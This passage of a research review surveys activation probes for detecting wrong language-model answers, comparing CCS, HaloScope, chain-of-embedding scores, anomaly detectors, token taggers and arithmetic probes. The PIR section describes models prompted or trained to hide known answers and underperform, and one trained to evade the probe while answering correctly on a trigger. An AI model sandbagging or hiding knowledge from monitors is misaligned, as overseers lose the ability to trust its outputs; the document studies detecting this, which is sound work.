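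A more realistic version inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One possible reason is that exactly one statement in each pair ends with the word Alice used, just as exactly one is true. Logistic regression with labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information. With an instruction-tuned model, Alice's opinion had to appear several times before the effect was as clear.

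The consistency loss may also contribute little to the method's success. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% without it, using the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly attributes the weakness to CCS's reliance on knowledge being the next most prominent difference within each pair, after normalisation removes the most prominent one. Real users often state opinions in their questions, so the failure in the Alice experiment is likely to occur in practice. Detecting it requires checked answers, including some to questions where the stated opinion is wrong.

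### The geometry of unlabelled outputs

CCS needs questions with two opposite answers. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start instead from ordinary answers that nobody has marked. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the last-token activation for each question and answer, and subtract the average over all of them. Call the result f.
2. Find the k directions v₁, …, vₖ along which these activations vary most, and their singular values σ₁, …, σₖ, which measure how much they vary.
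3. Give each answer the score ζ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)², which is high for answers far from the centre along those directions.
4. Provisionally label answers above a threshold as wrong and the rest as correct.
5. Train a small neural network on these provisional labels and use it to score new answers.

Because the method squares the projections, it doesn't matter which way each direction points. The method instead identifies wrong answers by assuming that they lie farther from the centre. Suppose correct answers form one tight cluster, wrong answers form another at distance D, and a share π of the answers is wrong. The centre of all the answers is then πD from the correct cluster and (1 − π)D from the wrong one. With 20% wrong, the squared distances are 0.04D² and 0.64D², so the wrong answers stand out. With 50% wrong, the distances are equal, and with 80% wrong the method would label the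 correct answers as errors. Real activations don't separate this neatly, and topic or length may vary more than correctness does. Even so, a user needs some idea of the error rate before trusting the labels.

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four sets of questions. The AUROCs for LLaMA-2-7B were as follows. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The CCS probe here was trained on the same model outputs as HaloScope.

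| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| CCS | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |

On TriviaQA and CoQA, a simple measure of how similar several sampled answers are to one another came within 0.02 of HaloScope, but it requires generating extra answers.

HaloScope's training labels need no human marking, but Du and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on labels for the whole training set reached 0.810, only 0.024 more than HaloScope. The test had about 200 questions, probably too few to measure such a small gap well. The more important comparison for a user is with a supervised probe trained on the same 100 answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good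 results on trivia with only 160 labelled answers, so HaloScope may save less labelling than it appears to.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, fit nothing at all. They average the activations over the tokens of an answer, separately at each layer. This gives a path h₀, h₁, …, h_L from the input layer to the last layer. For each step along the path, they measure the distance M and the angle A between neighbouring points, and divide each by the distance or angle between the two ends. The simpler of their two scores is

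CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [ M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / A(h₀, h_L) ]

A high score is supposed to indicate a correct answer, and it comes from a path that takes a long detour with little turning. For example, a path from (1, 0) to (0, 2) with (1, 1) as its only intermediate point scores 0.04. Replacing that point with (2, 2) keeps the angles the same but makes the steps longer, which raises the score to 0.45. The other score, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number with length M and angle A, averages these numbers and takes the length of the result. A single unusually large step distorts CoE-C less than it distorts the first score.

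Wang and colleagues found that longer detours go with correct answers by comparing correct and incorrect answers from one model, Qwen2-7B, on four datasets. The geometry doesn't require this pattern, but if it held for every model, later users could rely on it without labels of their own. On mathematics problems, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 for six of seven models but 0.384 for Qwen1.5-7B, where reversing the score would have given 0.616. CoE-C avoided the reversal, with an AUROC of 0.772 on that model. A user with a new model and no checked answers couldn't tell whether the CoE-R score needed to be reversed.

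### The contrast among answer options

In a forensic procedure called the Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies the same idea to multiple-choice questions. The method, Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), reads the activation at the last token of each answer option. Let x(q, j) be that activation for option j of question q, let c be the correct option, and let k be the number of options. The direction is the average difference between the correct option and its distractors over a set K of questions:

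w = (1/|K|) Σ [ x(q, c) − (1/(k − 1)) Σ x(q, j) ]

The outer sum runs over the questions in K and the inner one over the wrong options. For a new question, PIR computes r(j) = x(q, j) · w for each option and picks the option with the highest value. Comparing options within a question cancels whatever they share, such as the question's topic.

In the main version, K consists of questions the model "knows", meaning that it answers them correctly when it hasn't been instructed or trained to hide the answer. Identifying these questions requires an answer key, so this version is a supervised difference of means. Dingeto calls it reference-free because it needs no separate honest model and no outside collection of true and false statements. It does need very few checked answers. With ten known questions, it picked the right option 82% of the time, and using 160 did not clearly improve the result.

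The label-free version subtracts the average of the options within each question and takes the direction in which the remainders vary most. Its accuracy was 0.812 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 0.825 for the supervised direction. It scored 0.889 compared with 0.898 on school science questions, and 0.788 compared with 0.854 on cybersecurity. Dingeto still used labels to choose among the leading directions of variation.

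The sign is easier to determine with four options than with two. If the correct option differs from the others by d, subtracting the average puts it at ¾d and each wrong option at −¼d. The correct option is then alone on its side of zero and farther from zero than the others, which could determine the sign without labels. This would fail if an option stood out for another reason, such as its wording.

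Dingeto is mainly interested in models that hide what they know. When eight models were prompted to answer wrongly, PIR recovered the correct option for 70% to 87% of the questions they knew and only 28% to 40% of those they didn't, compared with 25% for guessing. In models whose training or modification suppressed correct answers, recovery was mostly between 85% and 93%. After a procedure meant to erase knowledge of hazardous topics, recovery fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known.

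The low figures for unknown questions matter for error detection. Ordinary mistakes often occur because the model lacks the right answer, and PIR can't find what isn't there. Dingeto's flag for hidden answers is

D = max r(j) − r(ŷ)

where ŷ is the option the model chose. D is large when the model recognises one option and outputs another. It is small when the model chooses the option it recognises, and also when it recognises none of them, so many sincere errors would pass.

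Dingeto tested D on two groups of questions, known ones that the model answered wrongly and unknown ones. The AUROC therefore measures how well D separates these two groups, not wrong answers from right ones. On a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, D's AUROC was 0.718, compared with 0.645 for a detector that used only the model's outputs. On two models built by other researchers, D scored 0.892 against the detector's 0.845, and 0.848 against 0.860. Dingeto fitted the direction used to compute D on the same model before it was modified, so a user needs that earlier version too.

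An experiment with freely written answers comes closer to ordinary error detection. Dingeto sampled several answers to each trivia question from an honest model and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. PIR picked a right answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance and 56% for a method based on agreement among the samples. However, selecting those questions required the reference answers. A model can also be trained to evade PIR. When Dingeto trained one to hide its answers from the readout, recovery fell to 34%, about the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer correctly when given a trigger.

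### Distance from trusted examples

An anomaly detector needs no examples of errors. It learns what activations look like when a model works normally and flags anything unusual. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. On each of 12 tasks, they trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule accepted sums whose first digit was one too high.

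The trusted examples were Alice's easy questions, which stand for questions that a person could check. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on these questions and combined the probes' outputs into a vector x for each question. They then computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors and scored new cases by the Mahalanobis distance,

√[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

which measures how far x is from the mean, relative to how much the trusted examples vary in that direction. A distance has no sign problem, since larger always means more unusual. On hard questions, the best detectors separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

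Mallen and colleagues also tested CCS on these models. On hard questions with Bob's name, a probe can follow Bob's rule or the truth, and they measured how much of the AUROC gap between the two each method recovered. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. The best supervised probe recovered 75% using only the easy ones. Unsupervised methods are attractive mainly because they can train on unlabelled hard questions, but here doing so made the results worse. CCS also needed labelled questions to determine its sign.

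Detecting Bob was easy in one respect, because a detector only had to notice the name. In a later blog post, EleutherAI, which led this work, used many names and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. The original approach did noticeably worse. Among detectors that judged each case on its own, the best used Mahalanobis distance on the activations and had an average AUROC of 0.87. Another method, which had access to the whole unlabelled test set, reached 0.94. The activation-based detectors were nearly perfect on most tasks but did poorly on three: science questions, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence implies another.

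Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector flagged those correct answers about as readily as his mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.866 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.856 where they differed. Such a detector therefore doesn't respond to wrongness itself. An ordinary mistake made while the model is working normally may also look no different from the trusted examples. The method suits errors that come from an unusual way of working, such as a hidden trigger, better than errors that come from gaps in knowledge.

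### Labels from automatic graders

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps supervised training but replaces human marking. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions that each came with a passage of text, though some of the passages don't contain the answer.

The researchers labeled each answer in two ways. First, a program checked whether the model's text contained the reference answer and, if it didn't, measured how similar the two were in meaning. For unanswerable questions, the program checked whether the model had declined to answer. Second, another language model, Mistral 7B, judged whether the passage supported the answer. The researchers trained the probes on Mistral's judgments. Once trained, the probes need only the activations, and they add less than 7 milliseconds to an answer that takes over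 4 seconds to generate.

On 5,000 test questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.744 for one that averaged all the activations to 0.858 for one that analysed each layer's sequence of tokens and then combined the layers. Simple measures of text similarity scored 0.41 to 0.42, or 0.58 to 0.59 if their rankings were reversed.

No human checked the test labels, so the 0.858 measures agreement with automatic grading, including any biases the probe learned from the judge. Some of the score may also come from recognising questions that the passage can't answer. A few hundred human-checked test answers would show how much of the score comes from detecting real errors. The approach is most useful when a source document is available during training, because a judge can then label answers without a reference answer for every question.

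### The references each method needs

The methods differ most in what they need for training and for settling which scores mean "wrong".

| Method | To train | To orient | To validate | To use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Checked right and wrong answers | The same answers | More checked answers | None |
| CCS | None, but questions must have two opposite answers | A few checked answers, or in principle a test with conjunctions | Checked answers, including cases where another feature could mislead the probe | None |
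| HaloScope | None for the provisional labels; 100 checked answers to choose settings | None, if errors are a minority and lie far from the centre | Checked answers | None |
| Chain-of-Embedding | None | Checked answers from one model; a new model may need its own | Checked answers from the model in use | None |
| PIR, known questions | An answer key for ten or more questions | The same key | An answer key for other questions | None, but needs candidate answers; the flag for hidden answers also needs an earlier version of the model |
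| PIR, label-free | None to find candidate directions; an answer key to choose one | An answer key, or possibly the lopsidedness of the options | An answer key for other questions | None, but needs candidate answers |
| Anomaly detection | Trusted examples, easy enough for a person to check | None | Cases known to be normal or anomalous, plus checked answers if the aim is to find errors | None |
| Automatic graders | Reference answers or source passages for the graders | The same labels | Human-checked answers | None |

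## Locating the error and telling which way it goes

A single score for a biography can show that something in it is probably wrong, but not which name or date. A readout that identifies a date as wrong doesn't show whether it is too early or too late. Locating an error requires labels for the parts of an answer, and determining its direction requires some information about the correct value.

### Scoring every token

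A whole-answer probe learns from one label per answer. A tagger learns from labels for tokens or spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) and gives each one its own score. The arithmetic need not change. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, apply an ordinary linear probe at every token i:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity, such as a name, date or citation.

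Most of the extra work is labelling. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for the entities in each long answer and marked each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues counted entities in the last group as fabricated, so the tagger may also learn to flag true but obscure facts. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. On passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

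A label covers a whole span, but the mistake may sit in one token of it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, and a tagger shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The training loss therefore has a part for tokens and a part for spans:

(1 − ω) Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

BCE is the log loss that logistic regression uses. The first sum runs over tokens, with a weight wᵢ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over spans and uses only the highest token score in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the tagger first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each span.

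An entity's final score is its highest token score. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the tagger had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that measures disagreement among sampled answers. Training small add-on weights inside the model raised the tagger's AUROC to 0.90.

Scoring a whole answer by its highest-scoring entity would make long answers look worse than short ones. Suppose a tagger wrongly flags 5% of correct entities, independently of one another. An answer with 30 correct entities then has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one flag. Whole answers therefore need a stricter threshold than single entities.

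### Marking where an error begins

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, use three tags: B for the token that begins an error, I for later tokens inside it, and O for tokens outside any error. Take the sentence "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 with her husband Pierre". She won that prize alone, so the last four words are wrong. Treating each word as a token, the end of the sentence might look like this:

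| | in | 1911 | with | her | husband | Pierre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | O | O | B | I | I | I |
| Tagger's output | O | O | O | B | I | I |

If the sentence had also given the year as 1912, the year would get its own B and "with" would still get one. Plain right-or-wrong labels would merge the two mistakes into one.

The tagger marked three words, all of them inside the error, so its precision (the share of marked words that are wrong) is 1. Its recall is 3/4, because it missed "with". The F1 score combines the two:

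F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

This is scoring by overlap. The tagger would get no credit on a test that required the exact span or the correct onset, because its only B tag is on the wrong word. A person checking the sentence would hardly care about the difference, so overlap is usually the more relevant measure for review. Onset scores matter more to someone who wants to stop a model as soon as it goes wrong.

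A classifier that tags each token separately can produce impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O. Gupta and Buscaldi add a conditional random field (CRF), which scores a whole sequence by adding up the scores for its tags and for the steps between them. Suppose the first token scores 1.0 for O and 0.6 for B, and the second scores 0.5 for O and 1.5 for I. Picking the highest-scoring tag for each token gives O, I. If the CRF gives the step from O to I a large penalty and every other step a score of zero, the best sequence is B, I, which scores 2.1, ahead of O, O at 1.5.

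On answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, adding a CRF to one classifier raised onset precision from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. F1 fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.31. With the CRF, a reviewer sees fewer wrongly marked onsets, but more errors are missed. The classifier also reads the answer in both directions, so it needs the finished text, whereas a linear tagger can run while the model is still generating.

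Onsets are hard to find because they are rare, with only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the SmolLM2 test set beginning an error. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore prefer PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the share of onset tokens, here 0.024. Their largest classifier had an onset AUROC of 0.895, which looks excellent, but its PR-AUC was 0.362, which is far above chance but would still leave many false alarms.

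### Letting a second model read the answer

Taggers, like whole-answer probes, can use activations from a model that did not write the answer. Gupta and Buscaldi got an onset PR-AUC of 0.471 on SmolLM2's answers using activations from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), compared with 0.362 using SmolLM2's own activations.

Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which could explain the gain. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore tested the reverse arrangement, in which the smaller SmolLM2 read answers from Mistral 7B. The best PR-AUC was 0.242 with SmolLM2's activations and 0.221 with Mistral's. This small gap is weak evidence because the test contained 57 onset tokens, each classifier had one training run, and two of the five classifiers did better with Mistral's activations. The procedure for choosing layers may not matter, since a random set of layers gave higher onset F1 scores than the selected layers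 on SmolLM2 for all four classifiers tried.

The evidence for a second reader is stronger at the level of whole answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives an "observer" model source passages, a question and a finished response, which the observer processes without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the response tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression.

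The training set has 15,090 responses in which people marked every span that the passages didn't support. Rathmayr and colleagues labelled a response positive if it had any such span, which discarded the spans' locations. They could have used the same annotations to train a tagger.

On 2,700 test responses from six models, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Averaging activations over the response beat using only its second-to-last token by at least 0.07 at every layer tried. For short answers, the signal was clearest at the answer token, but an unsupported claim can appear anywhere in a long response.

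Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. Rathmayr and colleagues used one untuned prompt, so a better one might close part of the gap.

The pooled figures are somewhat inflated because the six models had error rates from 9% to 56%, so a probe gains credit just by giving higher scores to the error-prone models. When computed separately for each model, the AUROC with the largest observer averaged 0.857. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, which matters for checking answers from a model whose activations are unavailable.

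A whole-answer probe and a span detector can also work together. LettuceDetect, a span detector that uses only the text, had an AUROC of 0.864 when its highest token score was used as the score for the whole response. A weighted average of that score and the probe's score had an AUROC of 0.924. A reviewer could rank responses by the average and use the detector's spans to decide where to look in each one.

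All these scores measure whether the passages support a response, not whether it is true. A response that repeats a mistake in the passages counts as supported, and a true statement that the passages omit counts as unsupported. The probe also transferred unevenly to another collection, where its AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

### What it takes to name a side

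Suppose a model gives the value a, the correct value is c, and the error is e = a − c. An error score estimates how likely e is to be nonzero. The direction of the error is the sign of e, and a tagger that marks a date as wrong doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late.

When a question has only two possible answers, the only difficulty is detecting that the model's answer is wrong, because the correct answer must then be the other one. If a model wrongly answers YES, the correct answer is NO. If a model answers YES to every question, all its errors are in this direction.

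A wrong number can be too high or too low. To tell which, a readout needs either an estimate of the correct answer c to compare with the model's answer a, or training errors labelled by direction. Probes that output numbers already exist. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes probes that recover the logarithm of a number in the model's input. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the approach to about 700,000 natural-language contexts, with error monitoring as one intended use. But a correct answer that the model failed to write may not be in the activations at all, unlike a number in the prompt, which the model can copy.

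### Decoding the given sum and the correct one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for wrong answers in three-digit additions with sums below 1,000. Gemma 2 2B got about 99% of 319,972 such additions right. All but one of its 3,329 errors had a wrong hundreds digit, so the probes decode only that digit.

Both probes read the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. One learns to predict the hundreds digit that the model will write, and the other learns to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum. A linear probe that outputs the digit as a number fails at both tasks, apparently because the activations for the ten digits lie roughly in a circle. The circular probe projects the activation onto a plane, measures its angle θ in radians and converts the angle to a digit:

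digit = 10θ / 2π

For example, an angle of 4.4 gives 7.0. In the late layers, this probe and two more flexible ones predicted the model's digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time.

The test had about as many wrong answers as right ones, so an overall accuracy of 90% means the correct-sum probe was right for at least about 80% of the wrong answers. The activations often carried the correct digit when the model was about to write a different one.

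The probe was probably not doing all of the addition itself. Sun and colleagues found that small neural networks could already recover the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes couldn't recover the sum until much later layers. They suggest that the activations hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe cleans up.

If the two probes disagree, the detector reports an error. Most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy, and some came close to 95%.

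The two decoded digits can also show whether a wrong answer is too high or too low. The correct sum of 327 and 471 is 798. Suppose the model is about to write 898. The probes would decode 8 as the model's digit and 7 as the correct one, and since 8 is greater than 7, the answer is too high. If the model were about to write 698, the probes would decode 6 and 7, and the answer would be too low. Using the digits to find the direction of the error is an inference from the design. Sun and colleagues test only whether their detectors can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they get the direction right.

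Accuracy could well be lower for direction than for detection, because a probe's mistake can reverse the apparent direction of an error without hiding the error. Suppose the model writes 698 and the correct-sum probe outputs 5 for the hundreds digit instead of 7. The two probes' outputs still differ, so the detector correctly reports an error, but the answer appears too high when it is actually too low, because 6 is greater than 5.

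Decoding only the hundreds digit can also give the wrong direction once sums can pass 1,000. If a model gives 1,020 for a sum of 980, the hundreds digits are 0 and 9, so the comparison suggests that the answer is too low when it is too high. The comparison does work for Sun and colleagues' word problem about pounds of flour, where the model answered 2,745 instead of 2,645, because the thousands digits agree.

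Because only about 1% of the model's sums are wrong, a detector that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag about five correct sums for every wrong one.

Detectors trained on bare sums were still about 85% accurate on word problems whose steps the model wrote as equations. When the model wrote the steps freely, the best detector reached 72%. On these freely written steps, the probes decoded the model's digit up to 87% of the time but the correct digit only up to 69%, and the direction of the error depends on both digits.

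Once the model has written its answer, anyone can read a from the text, so only c requires a probe. The comparison itself needs no supervision, as Sun and colleagues say, but the probe for c was trained on hundreds of sums with known answers. For addition, a calculator makes the probe unnecessary. The probe would be valuable on problems that nobody can solve independently, but training labels are hardest to get for those problems.

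### Watching a model write the wrong sign

In a long calculation, one sign can be the whole error. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, give an example in which Qwen 2.5 72B computes the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix. The method multiplies each entry in the first row by the determinant of a smaller matrix and combines the four products with alternating signs, + − + −. Qwen wrote a minus before the third product, which was −4 × 30 = −120, where a plus belonged:

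written: 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

correct: 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

Everything else in the solution was right.

Agarwal and colleagues collected such errors from five open models, on determinants and on integration by parts, a calculus technique that also produces many minus signs. A sixth, much larger model took part in a smaller run. They fed each solution back to the model up to the token just before the sign. At every layer they then converted the activation into logits as if that layer were the last, a technique called the logit lens. The sign lead at a layer is

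logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

This is an output margin computed at every layer, not just the last. In the Qwen example, the margin is +4.8 before any layer has run, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to the token in front of the sign. It turns negative in the middle of the network and does not become permanently positive until the last 5% of the layers.

Depending on the model and task, 70% to 100% of the errors with a clear final lead had their largest lead in the last quarter of the network. After a closer check of the early peaks on determinants, only 26 of 703 errors (3.7%) turned out to be settled early. But correct signs appeared just as late, except in Gemma 3 on determinants, where most peaked early. A minus that appears near the last layer is therefore no reason to suspect an error.

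The same few late layers produce both correct and wrong signs. In Qwen, two of them push towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes, while in Llama 3.3 70B the last layer reinforces whichever sign is already ahead. To test what this activity represents, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted a "minus" direction from the late layers. In Llama's integrals, this flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs but also all 24 correct ones. In Llama's determinants, it made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore encodes the minus sign rather than error. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether any direction separates correct minus signs from wrong ones.

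On determinants, Llama's lead was smaller when it got the sign wrong, as might be expected if a model is less decided when it is wrong. Its median lead ended at 26.0 logits for correct signs and 7.1 for wrong ones. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with a median lead that peaked at 6.9 logits for correct signs and 9.6 for wrong ones. A small lead would therefore suggest an error in Llama but, if anything, a correct answer in Qwen. As with the CoE-R score, a user would have to determine which direction suggests an error for each model.

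The "localization" in the paper's title refers to layers, not to places in the text. The positions of the errors in the text came from known answers. A computer algebra program gave the exact answer to each problem. A language model compared each wrong solution with that answer, found the first wrong value and kept the case only if the value had the right size but the wrong sign. A second model reviewed the decision, and a person settled ambiguous cases. Another model then marked the character where the wrong sign stood, and a program checked the position. The sign lead was used only after these steps.

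Someone auditing a new solution would have none of these markings and would not know which of its dozens of signs to check. For the alternating signs of a determinant, a short program that reads the text would probably be more useful than any activation readout.

Training a classifier to tell which way each error goes would also be difficult because one kind of error can be rare. Phi-4, the smallest model, wrote 181 wrong minus signs on determinants and only 30 wrong plus signs, from a bank of 2,050 problems.

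### Direction relative to a known answer

A change in a model's activations has a size and a direction, and the size alone doesn't determine whether the answer goes wrong. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this by taking multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and rewriting them in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. It measures the gold margin, the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The answer is right when the margin is above zero.

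Suppose the original question has a margin of 2, and the margin rises by 1 for each unit of the activation's first entry and ignores the second entry. A rewrite that changes the activation by (−3, 0) lowers the margin to −1 and causes an error. A change of (3, 0) has the same size but raises the margin to 5. A change of (0, 5) is the largest of the three and has no effect. In general, for small changes δ,

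change in margin ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the margin responds to each entry.

Hu and colleagues tested how well such quantities rank rewrites by their risk of causing an error. Qwen3-32B answered 601 rewrites of questions it had got right in their original form, and got 14 wrong. Used alone, the margin on the original question gave an AUROC of 0.954. Adding the size of the activation change and its growth between two late layers gave 0.974. Adding an estimate of how far the change pushed the gold margin down, based on g · δ, gave 1.000.

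A perfect ranking on 14 errors is fragile. A bigger limitation is that scoring a rewrite requires the original question, the activations for both versions, the gradient on the original and the correct answer, which defines the margin. Hu and colleagues write that the result is "not evidence for a detector that operates without clean references or labels".

The near-perfect AUROC is also partly expected, because a rewrite counts as an error when its gold margin falls below zero, and the original margin minus the estimated loss approximates that margin. The result mainly shows that the approximation is good at these layers. A similar estimate from the middle of the network, tested on other questions, reached only 0.683, while the original margin alone reached 0.869. A tester who has the correct answer, which the gold margin requires, can also simply compare it with the model's answer to the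 rewrite.

Hu and colleagues found little evidence that a direction could be learned once and reused on new questions, which would avoid the need for a clean run. The direction that mattered depended on the question and even on the order of its options. When they presented the questions with their options in four different orders, 28 of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order did so in exactly one, and none did so in all four. A correction computed from a question's own original version repaired 16 of 37 errors. Corrections taken from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148, and random changes of the same size repaired none.

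## Testing whether the probe adds anything to the text and the output

A user needs to know how much a probe improves on signals that are easier to obtain. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80, counting the words in each answer might do just as well. Wrong answers often differ from correct ones in ways that can be measured without access to activations. They may be unusually long, come from harder questions, or contain tokens to which the model gave low probabilities. Activations carry information about all of these, so a probe can learn them too.

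### The baselines a probe has to beat

| Baseline | How to compute it | Why it can predict errors |
|---|---|---|
| Length and wording | Count tokens, numbers, unfinished sentences and so on | Some models fail by writing fragments or running out of space |
| Question difficulty | Use the question's length, its topic or the number of steps it needs | Models make more mistakes on hard questions |
| Token probabilities | Take the average or the lowest log-probability of the written tokens | Models tend to give wrong answers lower probabilities |
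| Output margin | Subtract one candidate answer's logit from the other's | The margin can rank answers well even when the written answers are poor |
| Text classifier | Train a classifier on the question and answer as text | It can learn any visible pattern that goes with errors |

The text classifier should be trained on the same labelled answers as the probe and be able to follow an argument. TF-IDF, a common choice, can't do this because it only counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. A language model fine-tuned on the same labels is a stronger baseline. Another option is to ask a model to judge the answer and use its probability of YES as the score.

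A probe can have a higher AUROC than the baseline and add little to it, or a lower one and add a lot. The more useful figure is the gain from using both:

gain = AUROC(baseline + probe) − AUROC(baseline)

Suppose the probe and the baseline each have an AUROC of 0.80, their scores are normally distributed, and r is the correlation between them among answers of the same kind (correct or wrong). The best combination then has an AUROC of

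Φ( √(2 / (1 + r)) × Φ⁻¹(0.80) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0 this gives 0.88, with r = 0.5 it gives 0.83, and with r = 1 it stays at 0.80, because the probe only repeats the baseline.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* measures this gain on its two cybersecurity tasks. Its baseline has five parts: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and output signals such as token probabilities and agreement among samples. A logistic regression turns each part into one score, and a second combines the five scores, to which the probe then adds a sixth score.

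On the open-ended task, which was to detect made-up identifiers, the probe added only 0.002 to 0.004. For one model, the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the probe added 0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B, although it was weaker on its own there than on the open-ended task. When the baseline for Llama also included the full response, the gain fell to 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.026 to 0.052). Some of that gain may come from the activations representing the text better than TF-IDF, which the baseline used for its text part.

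Mistakes in building the comparison can make the gain from adding the probe look larger or smaller than it is. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 activation entries together with a few surface features. The surface features kept almost no weight, so the "combined" score was in effect the probe's alone. This can hide a real gain. On one set of logic questions, the baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683, but a corrected combination reached 0.734.

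Misreading the baseline's output can make a probe seem to add more than it does. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines software that computes P(True), the self-check used by Kadavath and colleagues. The software looked for the word "True" where Qwen3 models wrote an option label. On 500 trivia questions, this gave an average AUROC of 0.418, which would make almost any probe look good by comparison. Correcting the readout raised the average to 0.866.

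### A model that answers YES every time

The small model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions is a good test case because its written answers contain no information about which conclusions are true. Villuri and colleagues built the questions from 30 patterns of deduction, each written in 20 subject areas. For each of the 600 resulting sets of premises, they asked about the true conclusion and about a false one that differed by a single change of meaning. Most changes turned a statement into its opposite. Some swapped two nouns, so the false conclusion used the same words as the true one.

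Each of the 30 patterns was held out in turn, and a probe trained on the other 29 was tested on it. The layer was also chosen using only the training patterns. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, although only 50% of the model's answers were correct. This suggests that the model's activations encode the correct answer even when its output is wrong.

But the output margin, at 0.887, already gave about five sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing. The model's mistake was mostly in its threshold. It answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it would accept both a valid conclusion, which might have a margin of 3.2, and an invalid one, which might have a margin of 2.6. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

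The fitted threshold that raised accuracy from 50% to 81% was about 2.93. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81.4% accuracy, mostly because it had the same effect as moving the threshold. The examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the ranking largely unchanged.

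In larger models the probe's lead nearly disappeared:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
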